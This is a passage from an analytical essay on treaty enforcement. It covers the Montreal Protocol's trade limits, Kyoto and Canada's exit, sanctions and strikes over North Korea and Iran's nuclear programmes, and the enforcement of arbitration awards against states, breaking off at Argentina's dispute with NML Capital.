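In its 1987 form, Article 4 required each party to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 4*). Within three years, the parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from non-parties.

The parties had five years to decide whether it was feasible to extend the trade limits to goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they concluded that it wasn't, but until then an electronics exporter outside the treaty could not be sure of keeping its markets. Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and give no new subsidies, aid or credit for equipment that would help those countries make the chemicals.

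The treaty limited exports of the chemicals to non-parties through a counting rule. It defines a state's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. According to the text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from 1993. Suppose a state may consume 100 tonnes, makes 120 and exports 20. It is within its limit if the buyer is a party, but if the buyer is a non-party, its consumption counts as 120 tonnes and it is in breach. The parties later replaced this rule with a ban on such exports.

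A non-party could keep its trade without joining, but only if it met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a decision on Colombia under this exemption.

The current version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* also treats a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. A party therefore cannot accept the easy limits, refuse harder ones later and still trade freely.

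### Time and money for poorer states

Developing states that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each limit by ten years. China and India thought this was not enough and stayed out. Both had large home markets and exported few refrigerators, so the trade limits did not threaten them much.

In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich states pay the extra costs that poorer ones face in switching to other chemicals. They set the first three-year budget at $160 million and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

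The fund still operates, though its budget is shrinking. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous budget was a record $965 million, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion for the new period (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)). The secretariat considers the new budget adequate.

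### Russia and its neighbours miss the deadline

The parties also agreed on a procedure for states that fail to comply. A state can report its own difficulties, and a committee of ten parties then works with it to find a solution. The full meeting of the parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals. The first steps are close to what the managerial school recommends, but suspension is a sanction.

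In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and others warned that they would miss the 1996 deadline. Russia had by far the largest CFC industry among them. Its economy had collapsed, its factories could not afford new equipment, and as an industrial state it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund.

That December the other parties endorsed international aid for Russia, asked for a detailed timetable and regular data, and restricted its CFC exports to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the export limits, but the meeting adopted them. Most of the aid, about $60 million, came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that rich states finance. The fund considered the committee's view of a state's progress before releasing money. From 1998 the United States and other donors promised roughly $19 million more to close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of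 2000, almost five years late.

In the compliance condition, aid reduced g, Russia's gain from continuing the breach, while the export limits raised L. The aid was probably more important, because Russia had said from the start that it could not pay, and the factories closed only after donors financed their closure. But without the export limits, Russia could have used the delay to sell CFCs to customers whose usual suppliers had stopped production. Falling demand at home also helped. Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed.

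The parties agreed similar timetables with smaller post-Soviet states, including Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan, and warned that they might cut off CFC supplies to a state that missed its targets. A cutoff would have done more than raise costs for a state with no CFC factory, because its industries could not have kept using CFCs for long except by smuggling.

Smugglers had meanwhile been selling new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which the treaty did not limit. In 1997 the parties responded with a rule, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A*, that a party unable to stop production on time must ban exports of used and recycled stock, except for destruction.

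### What happened to the chemicals and the ozone layer

By the secretariat's count, the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by 2026. Scientists assess the ozone layer for the parties every four years. In 2022 they projected that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s as researchers' estimate for the Antarctic hole's recovery. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

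The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, but the Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. The size of the hole in a single year is therefore a poor measure of compliance with the protocol.

A more serious concern is that the treaty's limits do not cover ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, so states can comply fully while their industries damage the ozone layer. Negotiators left these chemicals out because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that industrial emissions are now holding back recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay from these emissions and from space debris at up to a decade.

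The largest known breach of recent years was in China. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and the next year they traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reports that emissions have since returned to expected levels. No state imposed trade restrictions. The breach seems to have been the work of companies that evaded Chinese law, so it shows that a great power will enforce the treaty at home when others expose a problem. That is easier for a government than giving up something it wants itself.

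Detection depended on measuring stations in South Korea and Japan that happened to be downwind. Many other regions have none, and in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new ones. The treaty now covers HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, but the parties still cannot explain why the atmosphere contains more of it than states' reports imply.

### Barrett's argument about joining

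The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits gave states a reason to join. Each state would otherwise have preferred to keep producing CFCs while the others cut back, but the limits made staying outside more costly as more states joined.

As a simplified example, suppose a state has 100 trading partners, and trade with each is worth 1 to it. Joining the treaty costs it 20, net of the benefit it gets from its own cuts. Members and non-members do not trade with each other.

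| Partners already in the treaty | State's payoff if it joins | State's payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 |

The state does better outside the treaty if there are fewer than 60 members and better inside if there are more. Above 60, each new member strengthens the incentive for the rest to join. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the difficulty of reaching that point by entering into force only once at least eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no state had to cut off trade as part of a small group.

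Members also had to be willing to carry out the threat. They had good reasons to ban CFC imports from non-members, because the ban protected their own manufacturers from rivals that ignored the limits. It also reduced leakage, the shift of production to countries outside the treaty. Once nearly every country had joined, the ban applied to very few. Some proposed AI agreements would similarly deny AI chips to non-members.

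The evidence for the threat's effect is indirect, because states seldom had to carry it out. South Korea is probably the best example. It had been expanding its CFC production, but it also exported cars, refrigerators and electronics to the treaty's members. It joined in 1992, shortly before the restrictions on products took effect. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it adopted the limits to protect its exports. China and India are evidence against the threat's effect, since they refused to join without funding.

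### Whether compliance was simply cheap

A sceptic could reply that states would have given up CFCs anyway. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. These estimates cover many decades and depend on uncertain assumptions, but even if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost.

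Industry had reasons to agree as well. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986. CFCs brought it little profit, and it was well placed to sell more expensive substitutes. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many states had cut CFC use before the treaty required it, a pattern consistent with each state following its own interests.

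This explains American support very well. The treaty required little of the United States that it would not have done anyway, so American compliance is weak evidence that a treaty can hold a great power to something it would rather not do. It explains other states' support less well, because most of them had less to gain and no company like DuPont. Early voluntary cuts also would not have stopped new factories elsewhere from taking over the market.

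The low cost was also partly a result of regulation. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1981, when new limits looked unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked likely again. Companies had little reason to invest in a more expensive chemical until they expected governments to restrict the cheap one.

A later amendment provides a small test of the trade limits on a great power. In Kigali in 2016, the parties agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. From 2033, they will restrict HFC trade with states that haven't joined the amendment. American makers of cooling equipment urged the Senate to approve it, partly to keep their access to foreign markets, and the Senate did so in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. But Congress had already ordered nearly the same cuts in 2020, so this agreement, too, required little more of the United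 States than its own law did.

### Kyoto and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich states' greenhouse gas emissions but did not restrict trade with states that stayed out. Together, the rich states were to cut emissions to about 5% below their 1990 level in 2008–2012. A state that missed its target had to make up the excess plus a further 30% of it (Jenish 2025, *Lessons for COP30*). A state that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would therefore lose 130 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period.

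Barrett had criticised this kind of penalty well before any country faced it. The penalty takes effect only in the next period, and the violator has to agree to a new target for that period, so it can demand a looser one to cancel out the penalty. It can also leave the treaty, or miss the second target too and have the penalty moved to a third period.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its government gave the required year's notice of withdrawal and said that staying in would cost about C$14 billion, mainly to buy emission permits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012 without any penalty under the treaty. This was sixteen days before the first period ended and long before anyone could have ruled on whether Canada had met its target.

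Like Kyoto, the Montreal Protocol lets a state leave on a year's notice. Leaving Kyoto ended the threat of a penalty, but a state that leaves the Montreal Protocol becomes a non-party, so the trade limits apply to it.

Kyoto was also a much worse bargain for some of its members. In a 2007 comparison of the two treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion for $12 billion in benefits. Cutting carbon dioxide was harder than cutting CFCs, which came from a few dozen factories, because it meant changing how a country produced most of its energy. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it.

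Copying Montreal's trade limits might not have kept Canada in the Kyoto Protocol. CFCs were in a short list of products, but manufacturers burn fossil fuels to make almost everything, so an effective ban would have had to cover most trade. Canada sent nearly three-quarters of its exports to the United States, which was outside the treaty. A general ban on trade with non-parties would therefore have given Canada a much stronger reason to leave than to stay.

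## Nuclear limits on Iran and North Korea: sanctions, withdrawal and force

Most states could give up CFCs without losing much. A government that gives up nuclear weapons may lose what it sees as its best protection against invasion, so the temptation to break a treaty against them is much greater. Other states have tried to stop North Korea and Iran with measures ranging from freezing bank accounts to bombing. North Korea built the weapons anyway. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 and kept to them until a year after the United States abandoned the deal.

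### A bargain with unequal duties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968 and has been in force since 1970. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. All other parties promise never to make or acquire such weapons and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges the parties to share the technology.

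Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and the ICJ advised in 1996 that they must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion. But the article sets no deadline, and no inspector checks whether the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty are disarming. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and neither country faced a penalty under the NPT. The five also hold the vetoes in the Security Council, which decides how to respond when another state breaks the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not breach it by building nuclear weapons.

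Most non-nuclear members have kept their promise. As with other treaties, this is weak evidence that enforcement works, because many of them never wanted a bomb or could rely on an ally's. The few governments that did want one provide better evidence.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure a state's nuclear material, compare the results with the state's own accounts, and install seals and cameras. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice.

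Inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. The board calls on the state to correct the breach and must report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the board may act if the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted to weapons. Otherwise a state could defeat the system by shutting inspectors out. He adds that if nobody knows what some material was for, the board still needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not.

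By 2022 the agency had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. No government has a veto on the board, but the board can do little more than cut off the agency's own technical help. Only the Security Council can order heavier penalties, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. Their measurements suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late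 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Many governments disagreed and held that it had to start again, because Article X requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have endangered the state's supreme interests. Their objection is sound, but a new notice period would have delayed the withdrawal only until April.

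Some governments also argue that a state already in breach should not be able to leave the treaty. Nothing in Article X supports this, but nobody has settled the matter. The Security Council discussed it in April 2003 and took no action. At a meeting of the treaty's members that spring, the chairman took charge of North Korea's nameplate so that the members would not have to decide whether North Korea was still one of them.

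North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Within a week the Security Council imposed sanctions, with China and Russia voting in favour, and it tightened them after each of the next five tests. By the end of 2017 the sanctions banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood, and limited its imports of refined fuel to 500,000 barrels a year. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018. The sanctions evidently hurt, because at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex if the United States would lift most of them. President Trump refused because the offer left out other suspected sites and the warheads.

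Enforcement has weakened since then. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions on North Korea in 2022. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the existing sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

The UN penalties came more than three years after North Korea left the treaty, when it had already tested a weapon. Making a government give up a weapon is probably much harder than stopping it from building one. Force had also become riskier. North Korean artillery could already reach Seoul, the South Korean capital, and any attacker soon had to consider nuclear retaliation too. The compliance condition set out earlier depends on other states being able to punish a violator after the breach, and North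 Korea's bomb made that harder.

### How sanctions spread through banks

In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean business. The bank's customers rushed to withdraw their savings, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million that belonged to North Korea. Banks in other countries closed North Korean accounts, although no law required them to.

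The United States agreed in 2007 to let North Korea have the money back as part of a new nuclear deal. For months no bank would transfer it, even though the United States had given permission. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then sent it through Russia's central bank, and North Korea shut down its reactor the next month.

These banks were afraid of losing access to the dollar. When two foreign banks settle a payment in dollars, the money usually passes through accounts they hold at American banks, and the US government can order those accounts closed. Measures that threaten foreign companies for dealing with a third country are called secondary sanctions. They allow the United States to make a French company choose between Iran and the American market, even though it cannot forbid the company to work in Iran.

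Suppose a company earns €5 million a year in Iran and €1,000 million from business that depends on the United States. If there is a 1% chance that working in Iran will cost it the American business, its expected loss is €10 million, so it does better to leave Iran, even if its lawyers are 99% sure that its work there is allowed. This caution, which goes beyond what the sanctions require, is called overcompliance. In the compliance condition, the loss L is so large that even a tiny probability p is enough to make the company leave. The risk is also credible, since in 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

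Unlike retaliatory tariffs, secondary sanctions cost the United States little, because most of the cost falls on the target and on other countries' companies. Foreign banks need dollars more than any other currency, so hardly any other state could do the same to the United States.

### The pressure that led to the 2015 deal

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not declared. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons need about 90%. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, as MyJoyOnline reports.

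Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. The resolutions required Iran to stop enriching uranium and restricted its nuclear and missile trade. Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, and had about 19,000 by 2013.

American and European sanctions put more pressure on Iran than the Security Council's did. A US law of December 2011 exposed foreign banks to sanctions if they handled payments for Iranian oil, with exemptions for countries that cut their purchases. The EU stopped buying the oil in July 2012. Iran's exports fell from roughly 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013, and its currency lost over half its value.

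In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted, and his government reached an interim deal that November. The sequence suggests that sanctions pushed Iran to negotiate, but they were not enough by themselves. American and Iranian officials had begun meeting secretly in Oman before the election, and the United States had signalled that it might accept some Iranian enrichment, which it had previously refused to do. Years of sanctions had not made Iran give up enrichment altogether, but they probably made it willing to accept tight limits once other governments stopped demanding more.

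Iran reached the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the EU. It agreed to keep its enrichment below 3.67% and its stock below 300 kilograms for fifteen years, and to run only about 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz for ten. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a year. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016.

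### A veto that brings sanctions back

The other governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, and they expected Russia or China to veto any attempt. Their solution, known as snapback, was to have the Security Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on restoring them. Under Resolution 2231 of July 2015, any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, all six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again.

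| Procedure | What the Council votes on | If a permanent member vetoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Imposing sanctions | No sanctions |
| Snapback | Keeping sanctions lifted | Sanctions return |

The procedure let one government restore the sanctions without anyone else's agreement. Russia and China had to give up their vetoes for this purpose in advance, and they did so for only ten years, so the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025. It gave Iran no comparable way to penalise a government that restored sanctions without cause. Iran could only stop keeping its side of the deal.

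### The United States leaves

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored all American sanctions by November, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Both points were true, but the United States knew this when it agreed.

Very little held the United States to the deal. The Obama administration had treated it as a political commitment and never asked the Senate to approve it as a treaty. The main sanctions remained in American law, and the president suspended them with waivers that he had to renew every few months. Trump only had to stop renewing them to leave. Iran argued that he had violated Resolution 2231, but lawyers disagree about whether the resolution obliged the United States to keep its own sanctions lifted. So the exit is better evidence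 about a president's promises than about binding treaties.

Iran did have one older treaty to rely on, a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States. Iran sued under it at the ICJ, which in October 2018 ordered the United States to let through medicine, food and parts needed for the safety of civil aircraft. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

The European governments wanted to keep the deal but could not make their own companies stay in Iran. Total, a French oil company with a share in a large Iranian gas field, explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. It had spent less than €40 million on the project and had some $10 billion invested in the United States. The EU passed a law forbidding its companies to obey the American sanctions, but most left anyway and gave commercial reasons. European governments also set up a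 company called INSTEX to arrange trade without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

Banks' caution had already weakened the deal while the United States was still in it. In 2016 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers in London to assure them they could lawfully do business with Iran. HSBC's chief legal officer, who had previously run the sanctions programme at the US Treasury, replied in the press that his bank had no intention of doing so. Such overcompliance, avoiding even lawful business, strengthens the threat behind sanctions but weakens the target's reward for complying, because the target doesn't get back all the trade it lost. It also harms ordinary people. A Swedish company stopped supplying dressings for Iranian patients with a painful skin disease, although American law exempted medical goods.

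### Whether pressure kept Iran within the limits

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American exit, while it waited for Europe to make up for the lost trade. In 2019 it began to exceed the limits in steps. By April 2021 it had stopped applying the Additional Protocol and was enriching some uranium to 60%, a level at which most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is done.

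A penalty gives a state a reason to comply only if complying would spare it the penalty. From late 2018 Iran lost most of its oil sales whether or not it kept to the limits, so the sanctions no longer gave it a reason to comply. The United States offered to lift them in return for wider concessions, but Iran had just seen how easily a president could restore them. The evidence suggests that relief from sanctions, more than the sanctions themselves, had kept Iran within the limits. However, the record is short, and we cannot know whether Iran would have kept complying as the limits neared expiry.

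The pressure also weakened over time. By 2024 Iran was again exporting about 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, mostly to small Chinese refineries. Those refineries did little business in the United States, so the threat of being cut off from it did not deter them.

### The strikes and the snapback of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. In the resolution, quoted by Saudi Gazette, the board stated that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan, and the fighting stopped two days later.

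The NPT gives no state the right to enforce it by bombing, and the Security Council had not authorised the Israeli and US attacks on Iran. Both states claimed self-defence. Many international lawyers reject that claim, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack with one.

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August, seven weeks before it expired. They offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but judged that Iran had not done enough. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, five short of the nine required, so nobody needed to use a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

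Snapback worked as its designers intended, but it could not make states apply the sanctions it restored. The EU brought back its own bans within a day or two. Russia and China called the move invalid, and China kept buying Iranian oil. American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage, so the UN measures added little. On 9 September, Iran had signed a plan to resume inspections, but it treated that plan as dead once the sanctions returned.

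### War and inspection in 2026

Some inspections continued for a while, and in November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the June attacks had not hit. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a second war with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

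Accounts differ on whether the new war damaged nuclear sites. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that it did. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, an Iranian account from early in the war, reports one strike on Natanz and says projectiles landed near the Bushehr power station at least three times. These accounts are compatible if the strikes in the new war were smaller than those in June 2025.

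The two sides signed a framework agreement in June 2026, but fighting has flared up repeatedly since July, and the US Navy is blockading Iran's ports, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, fifteen months after finding it non-compliant. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said the board had waited to give Iran time to cooperate. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Snapback had already restored the old UN sanctions, so any new ones would need an ordinary Council vote, which Russia or China could veto. Ali Vaez of the International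 Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

### What the bombing achieved

Force set Iran's enrichment back further than sanctions had. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. In October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding any damaged site, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. His inspectors have not been inside those sites, so he cannot rule out work that satellites would miss.

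The strikes also left the agency knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Before them, it calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but nobody outside Iran has verified how much survived. Shortly before the first war, Iran had also told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency has never inspected the plant and does not know exactly where it is. Murphy reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr in the last quarter.

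The bombing made a weapon harder to build, but it also lowered p, the chance of detecting an attempt. Which effect matters more depends on where the missing uranium is. If most of it is buried under rubble, the strikes may have delayed a weapon by several years. If Iran has moved a large part of it, a small hidden plant could finish the enrichment, and inspectors are less likely to find that plant than they would have been in May 2025.

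Iran passed a law in late June 2025 suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and it blames the attacks for the suspension, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, has ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended. He suspects that the request for inspections is meant to show how well American weapons worked. The four Western governments reply that Iran may not suspend inspections under any circumstances and that no technical obstacle remains.

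Those who say Iran must still allow inspections have the better legal argument. Iran owes inspection to the agency and to the treaty's other members. The United States is the only one of those members that attacked Iran, since Israel never joined the treaty. Iran therefore cannot respond by withholding inspection from all of them. But it has a practical reason to refuse, because the United States and Israel would learn where to strike next from any report on where its uranium survived.

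In the Gulf War of 1991, bombing missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme because the attackers did not know where it was. UN inspectors later found the rest and dismantled it. They were backed by the army that had just defeated Iraq, and a ceasefire resolution obliged Iraq to let them in, whereas Iran has accepted no such terms.

The second war has also hurt the United States. Fuel prices rose, and the president's party lost the Senate in November 2026. "The reason we lost is the war," Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). Trump agreed but said he would do it again.

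### The case for leaving the treaty

Iran has a stronger legal case for withdrawal than North Korea had, because the bombing of its inspected nuclear sites fits Article X's requirement of extraordinary events well. Iranian lawmakers relied on the article in March 2026 when they introduced a bill to leave the NPT. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, argued in Tehran Times that the treaty had brought Iran no benefit and had not protected it from attack by nuclear powers. Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Iran's ally Hezbollah, reports in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that others submitted another bill after the September referral. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were still debating an exit in mid-November.

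The comparison with North Korea supports the case for withdrawal. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked since, while Iran was bombed by two nuclear-armed states when it was still a member. Other governments that want to keep the option of a weapon will have noticed. But it is less clear that leaving protects a state, because North Korea could threaten Seoul and had China's support before it had any warheads.

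Iran was still a member in late November 2026, and the head of its Supreme National Security Council said the country's policy against building nuclear weapons had not changed. A notice of withdrawal would look like a decision to build them. It would give the United States and Israel three months to attack first, and it might embarrass Russia and China, which have defended Iran as a member in good standing.

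Talks on a new deal have stalled. The United States demands written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran is willing to discuss the stockpile but refuses to send it abroad. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asks what an agreement would be worth if the other side violated it two months later. The United States would struggle to reassure him even with a treaty, because a later president could withdraw from it and Iran has no penalty that would reliably prevent that.

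## Companies and creditors that pursue states

Iran could not punish the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. A company sometimes does better against a state than another government can, because it can sue for money and then try to seize the state's property in other countries. Argentina paid a group of investment funds billions of dollars after refusing for more than a decade. But Russia has paid almost nothing on a far larger debt, and Spain has paid only one of more than two dozen arbitration awards against it.

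### How a state lets investors sue it

An investor whose property a foreign state had taken once had two main options: suing in that state's courts or asking its own government for help. Its government might refuse, or give up the claim in exchange for something it wanted more. Investment treaties let the investor bring the claim itself. States that sign these treaties promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. They usually also consent in advance to arbitrate with any investor from the other state that accuses them of breaking those promises.

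A Dutch company with solar plants in Spain could therefore start a case without asking the Dutch government, and Spain could not stop it by refusing to take part. Each side usually names one arbitrator, and a third presides. If the company wins, the arbitrators order the state to pay damages. Unlike WTO remedies, these damages cover past losses and normally include interest.

Two conventions oblige national courts to act on such awards. The first, from 1965, created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which belongs to the World Bank Group. According to ICSID's *Recognition and Enforcement*, if a state does not pay, the winner can go to court in any member state, which must treat the money owed as if its own courts had ordered it in a final judgment. The court may not re-examine the award. Only a committee within ICSID can annul it, on narrow grounds. The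 second, the New York Convention of 1958, covers most other international awards and gives national courts a little more freedom. They may refuse an award if, for example, the state never agreed to arbitrate or enforcement would violate public policy.

### Why a winner may collect nothing

A court that recognises an award against a state may still be barred from seizing the state's property. Uría Menéndez's *The High Court of Australia enforces ICSID Award against Spain* describes a 2023 example. The court held that by joining ICSID, Spain had given up its immunity from a court order to pay but kept its immunity from execution, the seizure of its property.

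American law is fairly typical. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital, Ltd.* (2014), a foreign state's property in the United States is immune from seizure by creditors unless the state uses it for commercial activity there and a further exception applies, such as a waiver of immunity. Military property and central bank reserves have stronger protection, and almost every country bars creditors from seizing embassies.

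The rules therefore protect most of the valuable property a state keeps abroad. A creditor has to look for commercial assets, such as rents, trademarks or payments due to a state company, in a country whose courts will let it seize them. A state that expects this can move its money out of reach.

### Argentina and NML Capital

Argentina defaulted on its foreign debt in 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered its creditors new bonds on worse terms, and most accepted. NML Capital, a fund owned by Paul Singer's firm Elliott Management, refused and sued for full payment. NML relied on its bond contract, not on a treaty. Because Argentina had accepted New York law in that contract and waived its immunity as far as the law allowed, NML started from a better legal position than many investors with treaty awards.

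The fund NML won all eleven lawsuits it brought against Argentina in New York, but Argentina ignored the judgments. By 2014 Argentina owed NML around $2.5 billion.

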